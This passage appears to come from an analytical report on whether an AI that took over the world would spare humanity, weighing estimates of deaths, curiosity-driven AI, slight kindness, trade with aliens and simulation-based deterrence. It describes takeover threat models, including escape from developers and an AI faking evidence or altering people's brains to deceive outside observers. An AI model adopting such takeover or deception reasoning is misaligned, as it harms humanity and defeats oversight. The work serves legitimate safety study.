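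The small fractions assume that the AI is patient. An agent that values each year 1% less than the one before loses about 1% of everything by waiting a year, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over the world and more willing to make a deal with humans, so impatient AIs may not be the ones in charge.

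An AI could also lose more by sparing the Earth if it has competitors. If several AIs are racing for the same resources, a few days' lead may decide which one gets most of them, even though it hardly affects the total available. Christiano considered such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such a race.

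### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction and a death toll of about half of humanity if AIs that act against their developers' intentions take over. He counts people as dead if the AI scans them against their considered wishes or changes them into very different people without their consent. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover.

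The largest part of the estimate comes from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive won't be enough, because of impatience, competition or irrationality. That leaves about a 70% chance that they have such a motive and it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

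He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of humanity, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is about 51% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

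Greenblatt has revised these estimates more than once. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. With the other parts of his estimate unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

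*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) criticised the notes for overweighting intermediate outcomes. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident, which usually kills nobody but, when it does kill, often kills everyone. He expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. His overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 63% chance that a superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction together with "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions".

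The point about fighting back is a good objection to Greenblatt's picture of people dying as a side effect. The airliner comparison is weaker, because crashes kill everyone or no one depending on speed and impact, which have no obvious counterpart here. Nobody can check either forecast, and as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

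Neither man expects an AI to keep people alive because they are useful to study. Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everybody unless the AI chose to spare them out of kindness or in exchange for something.

### What the living Earth would have to be worth

Could the AI's own need for information supply the motive? Let *G* be the value of everything the AI could ever learn from life on Earth, and let *c*, as before, be the share that an archive would provide. A reserve is better than an archive only if

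(1 − c) × G > cost of the reserve − cost of the archive.

A year's delay would lose the AI 0.2 billionths of its eventual resources, so we assume a reserve would too. We also assume that an archive would use 0.001 billionths and capture 95% of *G*, while an archive and a zoo together would use 0.02 billionths and capture 99.9%. The percentages are invented. The table shows the AI's net gain from each plan, in billionths of its eventual resources.

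| Value of all that life could teach | Archive | Archive and zoo | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.08 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.97 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 998.98 | 999.8 |

The last row is more favorable to the living Earth than the forest example was. A value of 1,000 billionths means that knowledge from life would raise the AI's total output by only one part in a million. The AI could use a discovery in every factory it ever built, in every galaxy, but it would have to give up the Earth's resources only once.

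But *G* can include only what the AI would never have found any other way. If it would have made the same discovery itself a year later, learning it from life saves at most a year, which is worth no more than the 0.2 billionths that the AI gives up for the reserve. An AI with billions of galaxies would have plenty of room for its own experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, that humans are the best solution to almost none of the problems a superintelligence would have. If it wanted a variety of advice, for example, it could design minds that differed from one another far more than people do. The reserve also has to be better than the zoo, which with these numbers requires *G* to be above about 180 billionths.

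The table also leaves out the risk from people. If leaving people free added a one in a million chance that a rival AI would take everything, the expected loss would be 1,000 billionths, which cancels the whole gain in the last row. To prefer the reserve in that row, the AI would have to keep the added risk below about one in a billion. Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could manage that, but the AI may have to decide what to do about people long before it is that advanced. A wilderness without people can't build a rival AI, so the AI would have less reason to destroy it than to destroy a free society.

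## Could it want life for its own sake, out of curiosity or a learned wish to conserve?

So far this report has considered an AI that wants only paperclips and values life only as a possible means of making them. But an AI might have a final value that involves living things more directly. It could be curious, wanting to be interested whether or not it can use what it learns. Or it could want to conserve existing creatures, as many people want whales to go on living without expecting anything from them.

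If an AI wants whales to live, only living whales will satisfy it. A curious AI may find whales interesting, but it values life only as a means of satisfying its curiosity, so something equally interesting would do just as well, and something more interesting would do better.

### Interest as a rate of learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990 and has the most developed theory of what they would find interesting. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts from the fact that an observer who finds a pattern in some data can store the data in fewer bits. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity, for example, can record the paths of a thousand falling apples much more briefly than someone who doesn't. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description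 is still getting shorter. If *B* is the beauty of data *D* to an observer in state *O(t)* at time *t*, the interest of the data is

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

For a machine that learns in steps, this becomes a reward equal to the number of bits it has just saved:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where *C* is the number of bits the compressor needs to store everything the machine has seen. Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise the bits added by new observations would hide some of the progress.

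Suppose a curious AI makes three recordings and studies each for four days. The table uses invented numbers to show how many bits the AI needs to store each recording.

| Recording | At first | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A screen of random noise | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Birdsong | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

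The AI is bored by the dark room, where it has already learned everything, and by the noise, which contains nothing to learn. The birdsong gives it 4,000 bits of reward on the first day, 1,500 on the second, 500 on the third and none on the fourth. By then the AI may find the song very beautiful, in Schmidhuber's sense, but the song no longer interests it.

The rewards add up to 6,000, which is the difference between the first length and the last. This holds for any recording, because each day's final length is the next day's starting length and cancels out:

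(C₀ − C₁) + (C₁ − C₂) + … + (Cₙ₋₁ − Cₙ) = C₀ − Cₙ.

So the AI can never get more interest out of a recording than the recording's original length. To stay interested in birds, it needs new songs with patterns it hasn't learned, and the more it knows about birds, the fewer such songs there will be.

Schmidhuber's first rule for building a curious AI is to store everything it has ever observed, because this data, which he calls "holy", is the only basis for all it can know. An AI that followed the rule would keep a very good archive. But the rule protects only the AI's records, and the AI could go on looking for patterns in its record of a bird after the bird was dead.

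We usually call something interesting when we expect to learn more from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) adopt this meaning in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, because a machine has to choose what to study before it knows what it will learn. They ask whether past progress predicts future progress, and prove that in their mathematical setting the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They found the same trend in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer program. An AI that used this rule might lose interest in a forest after a long time without a discovery, even if it would have found something surprising by studying the forest for much longer.

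Herrmann and Schmidhuber also discuss systems that use a language model to judge what is interesting, on the theory that the model has absorbed human taste. They object that what teaches a human something new won't necessarily teach a machine anything, since they know different things and learn differently. For the same reason, people's fascination with rainforests doesn't show that a superintelligence would share it.

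### The noisy television

Some simpler curious machines are rewarded for surprise, so they seek out whatever they predict worst and would prefer the screen of noise to the birdsong. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents of this kind in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, without giving them the score. Many did surprisingly well. One discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and agents often learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

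The same researchers then built a trap that people had discussed as a thought experiment. Their maze had nine rooms, with a reward in the last one. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the curious agents an action that switched it to a random channel, the agents learned far more slowly, because they could always surprise themselves by changing the channel. Some did eventually learn to reach the reward.

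Schmidhuber had recognised this problem by 1991. According to the short history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to count something as interesting only if the machine got better at predicting it over time. This is much harder in practice, because a machine can't easily tell noise from a pattern it hasn't found yet. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a machine using a later method would ignore a television that flipped between a few pictures, but might watch forever if the pictures were always new.

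*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. One neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second estimates how wrong the first would have been before its latest update. The reward is this estimated old error minus the new error. On random noise the two are about equal, so the agent gets almost no reward for watching it. In noisy versions of a maze and several Atari games, Hou and colleagues report better exploration and higher scores than with earlier methods.

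Researchers have made progress in stopping curious machines from preferring noise to everything else. But a machine that rewards itself for learning might still prefer to learn from artificial sources rather than natural ones.

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered on its blog. He proposed progress in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. During audience questions, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could better achieve this goal by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

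Suppose the device encrypts a trillion zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks random, and the AI needs about a trillion bits to store it. With the key, the AI can store the same output as a short decryption program, the 256 bits, and an instruction to write a trillion zeros, which saves almost a trillion bits. The device can then start again with a new key. Schmidhuber also gives a version of his measure that penalises slow programs by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. This hardly helps, since a program that took 30 trillion steps to decrypt the output would add only about 45 bits.

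Living things can't provide as much reward as this device. The archive described earlier, with one genome for each eukaryotic species, held about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Even if the AI could compress all of that to nothing, a device that encrypted a trillion bits a second would provide as much reward in about five hours. A programmer could forbid this trick, but would then have to anticipate every other one before the AI found it.

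Schmidhuber's theory may still be right about human curiosity. People don't spend their lives in front of such devices, perhaps because they have other desires, get tired, and can't remember a trillion bits. But those limits would matter much less to a superintelligence.

### Musk's curious AI

A superintelligence might not have a drive like this at all. Schmidhuber himself says that a sufficiently general learning system would discover when exploring was worthwhile. He would build curiosity in because it saves computation in machines with limited resources. In their reply to readers on If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky similarly argue that chess programs win without the dedication human champions need, and that a superintelligence could test hypotheses without being fascinated by them. It might therefore be curious for its own sake only if its developers tried to make it so or training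 did so by accident.

In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just started the AI company xAI, proposed making its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as the Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a moral code might flip to the opposite one.

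Schmidhuber had been optimistic for similar reasons. He has predicted that AIs would be fascinated by life, and according to If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, he believed that an AI that liked simplifying things would end up loving humans because they are so good at it. But by his own theory, that fascination should last only while the AI can learn more from life than from its other options.

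Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he says he feels "deep affection" for the plan but thinks that nobody could carry it out and that it would be bad if they did.

Alexander begins with the second objection. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI that found humans interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness, or want half of them to suffer as a control group. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, he writes, but after seeing what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats would struggle before drowning. Leaving human society alone also seems an inefficient way to study it. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, and run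 many simulations, most of them crude. He thinks it would then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

He expects an archive first, then a simulated zoo, and finally neither. The first step is the most plausible, since a curious AI would lose information if it destroyed people before recording them. The last step depends on whether studying humans would ever become less rewarding than a new experiment. Human societies keep changing, so there would always be something new to learn, but it would be strange if the AI always learned more from studying them than from any other use of the same resources.

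Musk might answer that interfering with people would spoil the data, as the essay on complexity argued for AIs that find us useful. That would give a curious AI a reason to leave some people alone for a while. But Musk compares us with Mars, a lifeless planet that nobody has tried to make interesting, so his comparison doesn't show that people are more interesting than whatever else the AI could make out of the Earth.

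Alexander's first objection is that nobody knows how to build such an AI, because developers train AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and can't directly check what goal a system has learned. Suppose they reward every action that looks curious, and the AI uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. A powerful AI with that goal could destroy the solar system, because it can be certain about what is in an empty one. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and might stop people from having children because new people would make the world harder to know.

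xAI has already had trouble controlling a much simpler trait. In If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Soares and Yudkowsky recount how the company told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said he had tried to fix the problem by changing Grok's instructions, but that it lay deeper, in the underlying model. The incident doesn't tell us much about what a curious superintelligence would do with us. It does show that a company can ask an AI to care about evidence and get something very different.

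Alexander adds that a mistake with this plan would be hard to undo. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, but an AI he made curious from the beginning would have no reason to listen. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, argues that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it good values, and wouldn't protect people anyway.

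### Why people are rarely the best answer

Soares and Yudkowsky think that Musk and Schmidhuber make a common mistake. People pick something they like, such as truth, beauty or art, notice that humans produce it, and conclude that an AI that valued it would keep humans. To show the flaw, *If Anyone Builds It* replaces these attractive words with a duller one, "symmetry".

An AI that loved symmetry would keep humans alive only if they were the best available source of it. Humans are symmetrical, and they make a lot of car wheels, which are even more so. But the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, or turn our cities into factories that made symmetrical objects faster than we do.

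Suppose the AI had an odd notion of symmetry by which humans were the most symmetrical kind of thing. The humans alive today would still not be the most symmetrical ones possible, so the AI could clone the best of them or design better ones. It would also have no reason to let them walk around, since it could keep more of them if it used less space and fewer resources on each. Farmers did much the same with hens. They bred birds that laid faster than their ancestors and kept them in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Other people have pressed for better conditions because they care about the hens, a motive that wanting eggs would never have given them.

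Humans would therefore have to pass three tests. They would have to be better than anything else the AI could make from the same resources, existing humans would have to be better than any the AI could breed or design, and humans would have to be at their best when free. These tests are hard to pass, and replacing "symmetry" with "truth" or "interest" doesn't make them much easier.

But the argument assumes that the AI puts everything into whichever source is best. That makes sense if a second unit of symmetry is worth as much to it as the first. An AI with a taste for variety would behave differently. Suppose it cares about *N* kinds of thing, and its utility is

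U = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x_N,

where *xᵢ* is the share of its resources that it devotes to kind *i*. A little of something new is worth more to this AI than a lot more of something it already has, and it does best by giving every kind the same share, 1/*N*. If it cared about a billion kinds, each would get a billionth of its resources. By Greenblatt's estimates, that is probably enough to leave the Earth undamaged.

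Such an AI would keep things for their own sake, as a museum does, rather than for what they produce. Whether it would help us depends on how it sorted things into kinds. If "human society, left alone" were one of the billion kinds it wanted to keep, we would have a reserve. If the kind were "intelligent life that evolved", the AI might find a better example, or decide that a small managed population represented it well enough. A taste for variety that happens to include free people is nearly as specific as caring about people, so Soares and Yudkowsky could fairly say that a good outcome for us would still depend on a coincidence.

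Making the AI more curious wouldn't help either, because the more it cares about finding things interesting, the more reason it has to replace us with something that interests it more. But even a weak wish to let existing creatures live would count in their favour, and a stronger wish would count for more.

### A slight wish to let others live

Suppose an AI mostly wants paperclips, but also values the survival of life on Earth as much as a share *w* of all the paperclips it could ever make. It would spare the Earth if *w* were greater than the share of paperclips it would lose by doing so, which Greenblatt estimates is probably under a billionth. An AI that valued all those paperclips a hundred million times as much as life on Earth would have a *w* of about ten billionths, so it would still spare us.

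Christiano made a case along these lines in his exchanges with Soares in 2023. People care a little about creatures that have no power over them, though they often care more about other things. He pointed out that someone who cares about cows in this way wants the actual cows to get what they want, and wouldn't be satisfied with objects that looked like ideal cows. If an AI picked up even a trace of this attitude, the argument about symmetry wouldn't apply to it, because it would want the existing humans to be all right rather than try to find the best possible ones.

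Soares replied that human kindness came from the particular way humans evolved, and that we shouldn't expect a machine that developed differently to have it automatically. There are also many ways to get such a wish slightly wrong. "Let existing beings have what they want" leaves open which beings count, which of their wants matter, and whether it is acceptable to change a want instead of satisfying it. An AI could have a strong wish that closely resembled kindness and still do something terrible to us.

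Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) gives a more detailed version of the hopeful case. He imagines that we discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent this safely and with very little sacrifice. Nesov thinks AIs might plausibly come to have a similar attitude to us because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, perhaps with some help from developers' efforts to give them good values. We would then survive and live well, but the AIs would keep nearly all the resources in the universe, and we would never be able to become their equals.

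Nesov also argues that being useful can lead to being treated badly. Farmers treat chickens badly because chickens are useful to them, and conquerors have exploited the people they defeated for the same reason. In his view, a fully developed superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by treating us badly. If it kept us at all, it would do so because it cared about us slightly, and it could then easily treat us well. If he is right, people may be wrong to hope that an AI will find us useful.

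A wide range of concern for us could lead AIs to keep us alive without sharing any real power. One of Nesov's readers thought this outcome depended on a very fragile balance, because AIs that cared a little less would let us die and AIs that cared a little more would share some power. But if a billionth of the AIs' resources is enough to save the Earth, and a real share of power begins at, say, 1%, then the most generous AI in the range gives up ten million times as much as the least generous. It wouldn't take a remarkable coincidence for an AI to fall within that range. The greater danger is that the AI's concern for us is exactly zero, or that it cares about something that only resembles our welfare.

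Human writing contains a great deal of sympathy for animals, strangers and imaginary creatures, and a model has to represent that sympathy to predict the text well. But it also has to represent cruelty, so it can write convincingly as either a conservationist or a poacher. Grok's remarks about Hitler presumably drew on human writing too. What a model learns to predict also differs from what it will want once developers have trained it to pursue goals. Nesov's premise that the AIs would care at least a little is plausible, but it depends on the later training keeping the kinder attitudes and on the AIs passing them on to every successor they build. Nesov accepts that the AIs would have to prevent their values from drifting.

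Other readers doubted the comparison with human behaviour. People have driven species to extinction and treated indigenous peoples terribly, and these readers saw no reason why an AI that learned from people would be any better. Nesov answers, at least for animals, that the species in trouble are mostly those that are expensive to save, or that people fail to notice or can't agree to protect. A superintelligence would have fewer of these difficulties. Another reader observed that people spend something on endangered species and historical objects, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough for us. The world spends very roughly a thousandth of its income on protecting nature, which is about a million times the fraction Greenblatt thinks we would need.

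### What people choose to conserve

Even a generous AI may not want to keep us as we are. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky mainly expect an AI to have strange desires of its own. They think the human wish to preserve nature is an accident that an AI is unlikely to share, and they doubt the wish would do us much good even if an AI had it.

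People don't conserve all species equally. They make a great effort for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little attention. Many would be glad if malaria-carrying mosquitoes died out. Screwworm fly larvae eat living animals from the inside, and the United States spent decades getting rid of the fly by releasing vast numbers of sterilised males. Soares and Yudkowsky ask whether people with better technology would leave such parasites alone, or at least alter them so that their victims felt no pain.

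This may well be right for the victims. But an AI with a similar attitude might find some part of human life as unpleasant as we find screwworms. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest it might create a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. It would then be much like a conservationist who keeps a species but removes what seems horrible about it. A wish to preserve humanity wouldn't rule this out, though Christiano's kind of concern would, as long as the AI respected what people themselves wanted.

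Conservationists also tend to care more about species than about individuals. They poison rats on islands to save seabirds, and in 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe because the European breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. Many people were horrified, but the zoo was following a recognised policy for keeping the captive population healthy.

The same distinction appears in the discussion of Nesov's post, where one reader suggested that an impatient AI with only a slight interest in our survival might convert the living world into computers before saving anyone. Nesov replied that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence wouldn't need to scan people first. It could kill everybody now and restart humanity later, when convenient, using genetic data, internet archives, and AIs that pretended to be humans until the first new generation had grown up. He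 says this would kill everyone alive today but preserve the future of humanity.

An AI that wanted humanity to continue might be satisfied with this plan, and would need only an archive in the meantime. An AI that cared about the people who already exist would have to keep them alive, or at least scan them carefully enough that they would regard the copies as themselves. Only an AI that also cared about how they wanted to live would have a reason to leave them a reserve.

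## Could it keep us as evidence or trade goods for other civilisations?

The paperclip AI doesn't care what happens to people, but it may one day have to deal with aliens who do. If they would trade for us, or would judge the AI by how it had treated us, it could end up with more paperclips by keeping us in some form. This is a separate reason from studying people to predict aliens, which an earlier section considered. What the AI would have to keep depends on whether the aliens want to trade for us or to judge how it treated us.

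### Selling the record

In a footnote to their reply to readers on If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky say the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living is one where an AI sells records of us to aliens. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to harvest every star it can reach. The probes eventually meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence, and some of these aliens buy a copy of the records. The buyers might then run digital humans for their own purposes. Soares and Yudkowsky say these humans could argue in their alien zoo about whether everyone had technically died. They don't consider this a happy ending either.

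One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* wondered why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want us in a zoo. The reader suggested that there may be a great many aliens, so even if most have no interest in us, a few might.

Even a very unlikely sale could justify keeping records of us. By the earlier estimates, detailed records of 8 billion people would weigh at most about 500 tonnes. Suppose the AI has a one in a billion chance of someday trading them for an asteroid ten kilometres across, which might weigh a trillion tonnes. The expected return is 1,000 tonnes of material, so the AI should keep the records if scanning everyone uses less than the remaining 500 tonnes.

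Information is hard to sell, though. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The AI could get round this by showing the aliens one town as a sample. Forgery is a harder problem. An AI that had kept nothing could invent a planet and sell its history, and buyers who couldn't tell the difference would pay less for genuine records too. But even at a much lower price, 500 tonnes of storage would still be worthwhile.

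The prospect of a sale gives the AI almost no reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime, because if a buyer wanted living humans, the AI could make them from the record when the buyer arrived. Suppose keeping a small population alive uses 1 unit of resources a year and rebuilding one from the record uses a million. If the buyer arrives in 100 million years, keeping the population alive until then uses a hundred times as much as rebuilding it.

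The prospect of a sale gives the AI a reason to keep an archive, but the buyer decides what becomes of it. Kind aliens might give the people in the record somewhere to live, as we might do for an AI's makers if we met the AI that had wiped them out. Alexey Turchin, in *Message to Any Future AI*, argues that an AI hoping to trade humans wouldn't torture them, because that would ruin the trade. This is true only if the buyers object to torture, and the paperclip AI would sell to whoever paid the most.

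### People as proof of restraint

If another civilisation judged an AI by how it had treated its makers, the obvious proof of good behaviour would be that they were still alive. An AI might want such proof because it is uncertain about its neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have proposed that some civilisations expand through space very quickly, but are so rare and so young that their light hasn't reached us yet. If humanity appeared early in the history of the universe, as their model suggests, an AI from Earth should expect to meet others later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years.

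The model may be wrong, but the argument requires only that the AI can't rule out such a meeting. The AI also couldn't know in advance what the others would be like. An alien AI loyal to its makers might punish an AI that had killed its own, or refuse to trade with it. Even one without such loyalty might conclude that the newcomer was a ruthless maximiser that would betray its partners too.

Killing people is irreversible. The 2023 open letter made this point about uses for humans that the AI might discover later, but here the AI could lose its reputation with other civilisations. Since sparing people would take only a tiny share of its resources, it might do so as insurance.

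But if sparing people is so easy, doing it proves very little. Suppose an observer believes that one AI in ten is trustworthy, and that every trustworthy AI spares its makers. If nine in ten of the untrustworthy ones do so too, because it takes so little, then finding the makers alive raises the chance that an AI is trustworthy from 10% to only

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%.

If just one in a hundred of the untrustworthy AIs spares its makers, the chance rises to

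0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

An AI that wanted to impress other civilisations might therefore have to be far more generous than keeping people alive requires, just as a rich man may have to give away much of his fortune before anyone believes he is generous. But a dead Earth would show in both cases that the AI was untrustworthy, since in this example no trustworthy AI kills its makers. So the AI might spare us just to avoid standing out.

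Outsiders sometimes care how the powerful treat the weak. In 2011 Australia stopped exporting live cattle to Indonesia for about a month after television footage showed cruelty in Indonesian abattoirs. But the two countries kept dealing with each other on almost everything else. Humans might matter about as much as cattle in negotiations between superintelligences.

### Three ways of deciding

How strongly the AI should respond to possible judges also depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to connect its acts with their outcomes. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act would cause, so it spares people only if it expects somebody to find out and treat it better as a result.

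Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Sparing people would be good news if AIs that spare their makers tend to do well, but killing them would be better news if the AIs that survive tend to be ruthless.

An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if its choice also determined what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. If an AI of this kind spares its makers, it should expect similar AIs elsewhere to spare theirs. People who think an AI would preserve us as a signal generally find this version of the argument the most promising, because the AI might want to live in a universe of cooperative AIs.

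However, the paperclip AI gets more paperclips when distant AIs deal fairly with it, not when they are kind to their own makers. A procedure that told AIs to deal fairly with partners who could check on them and reciprocate would secure that fair treatment, and needn't protect makers who could do neither. Under functional decision theory, the AI has a reason to spare us only if its powerful neighbours insist on it.

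Turchin thinks the AI owes us something for creating it. He compares the AI to the hitchhiker stranded in the desert in a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town in return for money, but the hitchhiker can pay only after they arrive, and will then be tempted not to. If the driver can tell who will keep a promise, only hitchhikers who would pay get a ride.

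The comparison fails because developers, unlike this driver, can't read a superintelligence's intentions, and competition may lead them to build it without knowing whether it will do anything for them in return. Turchin replies that another laboratory would have built a different AI, so each AI owes its existence to its own makers. Even so, if its makers would have built it whether or not it helped them, an AI loses nothing by refusing.

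### Could anyone check?

Any distant judge would also have to find out how we were doing. Astronomers on a planet 100 million light years away would now see Earth as it was in the time of the dinosaurs, because light takes that long to reach them. To learn about people, they would have to wait, come here, or believe what the AI told them.

The AI could fake almost anything other civilisations might look for. It could send out invented recordings, or alter people's brains so that they smiled for visitors. It could also follow Nesov's plan and restart humanity from an archive just before the visitors came. If these civilisations expected such tricks, they would stop treating happy humans as evidence, and the AI would have no reason to provide any. It could invite observers early or leave durable records, but it would control what they saw and what the records contained.

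Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better ways to establish trust. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or build a third AI together to represent them both. If so, neither would need evidence of how the other had treated its makers.

It is dangerous for an AI to let a stranger inspect its mind, because the stranger may be cleverer and find a weakness. The stranger may also present a false mind in return. An AI might therefore prefer evidence it could examine from outside, such as living people. But an AI able to forge its own mind well enough to fool another superintelligence could surely also fake a village of contented people. Living people would be useful proof mainly in the narrow range of cases where minds are too risky to inspect but planets are still safe to visit.

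Some judges might instead prefer ruthless allies, or see an AI that gave up a planet for its helpless makers as an easy target. As long as nobody is watching, sparing people lets the AI choose between mercy and ruthlessness later, but it would still have to guess which kind of judge would arrive first.

The signal gives the AI a reason to keep a zoo, since the civilisations judging it can't meet beings stored in an archive. If those civilisations cared about welfare and could measure it, the zoo would have to be comfortable. The AI would need to leave its makers a reserve only if the civilisations also wanted them to be free and could check that they were.

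### A test it cannot rule out

A young AI can be fairly sure that no aliens are nearby, but it may be much less sure that its world is real. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people use this doubt as a deterrent. He promised that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise couldn't tell whether it was simulated. Bostrom later discussed a similar idea under the name "anthropic capture".

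Turchin's message tries to increase the AI's doubt. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5 or more, the chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour at 0.1, and the chance that the test is mainly about how it treats its makers at 0.1. This gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or half a percent. If failing the test means being switched off, the AI should be willing to spend up to half a percent of its resources on passing. Turchin thinks kindness to humans would take less than a millionth, so it would get back at least 5,000 times what it spent.

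Turchin also tries to show that people are worth slightly more to the AI than their atoms. He allows about 10 tonnes of material for each person in an efficient space habitat, or roughly 100 billion tonnes for everyone. He suggests that humans are 1% as useful to the AI as all its resources, but doesn't derive the figure. People might still be worth more than 100 billion tonnes of rock, which is very little to an AI with a solar system. But the calculation supports keeping people in a space habitat, not on the Earth, which weighs 60 billion times as much. Turchin admits that preserving us by keeping the whole Earth would use the most resources while the AI is young, but recommends it anyway.

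His estimate of the test has a more serious problem, which Donald Hobson pointed out after reading an early version. An AI that wants only real paperclips can't lose any by being switched off in a simulation, because nothing it does there produces real ones. It should therefore act as if its world were real. Turchin answers that real aliens might be watching, or that developers might be testing a copy of the AI before deciding whether to release it. The second is a good answer for an AI that hasn't escaped yet, but it doesn't help much once the AI appears to have taken over the world.

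Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, avoids the problem by offering the AI real planets. He proposes that if humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, our descendants should run many simulations of societies like ours and watch what an unaligned AI does whenever it takes one over. To pass, the AI must leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them. It must also do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets outside the simulation, while one that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

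Let *p* be the chance that the AI is in one of these simulations and *b* the chance that its world is real. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets in the first case and loses it one in the second, so it should spare the Earth if

10 × p > b.

If these are the only possibilities, *p* has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. Simulations that reward nothing drop out, because a simulated planet makes no real paperclips. But other simulators might give ten planets to AIs that killed everyone. If the chance of this is *r*, the condition becomes

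10 × p > b + 10 × r.

With *p* at 30%, *r* at 25% and *b* at 45%, sparing the Earth is only slightly better, at 3 planets to 2.95. If *r* is as high as *p*, sparing it is always worse.

Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness. Matolcsi answers that people's descendants would be among the most likely to simulate the years just before superintelligence, and that posts like his are evidence of what those descendants would want. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also thought people would give up much more than a billionth of the universe to survive, and mentioned simulations of this kind as a way to make that trade.

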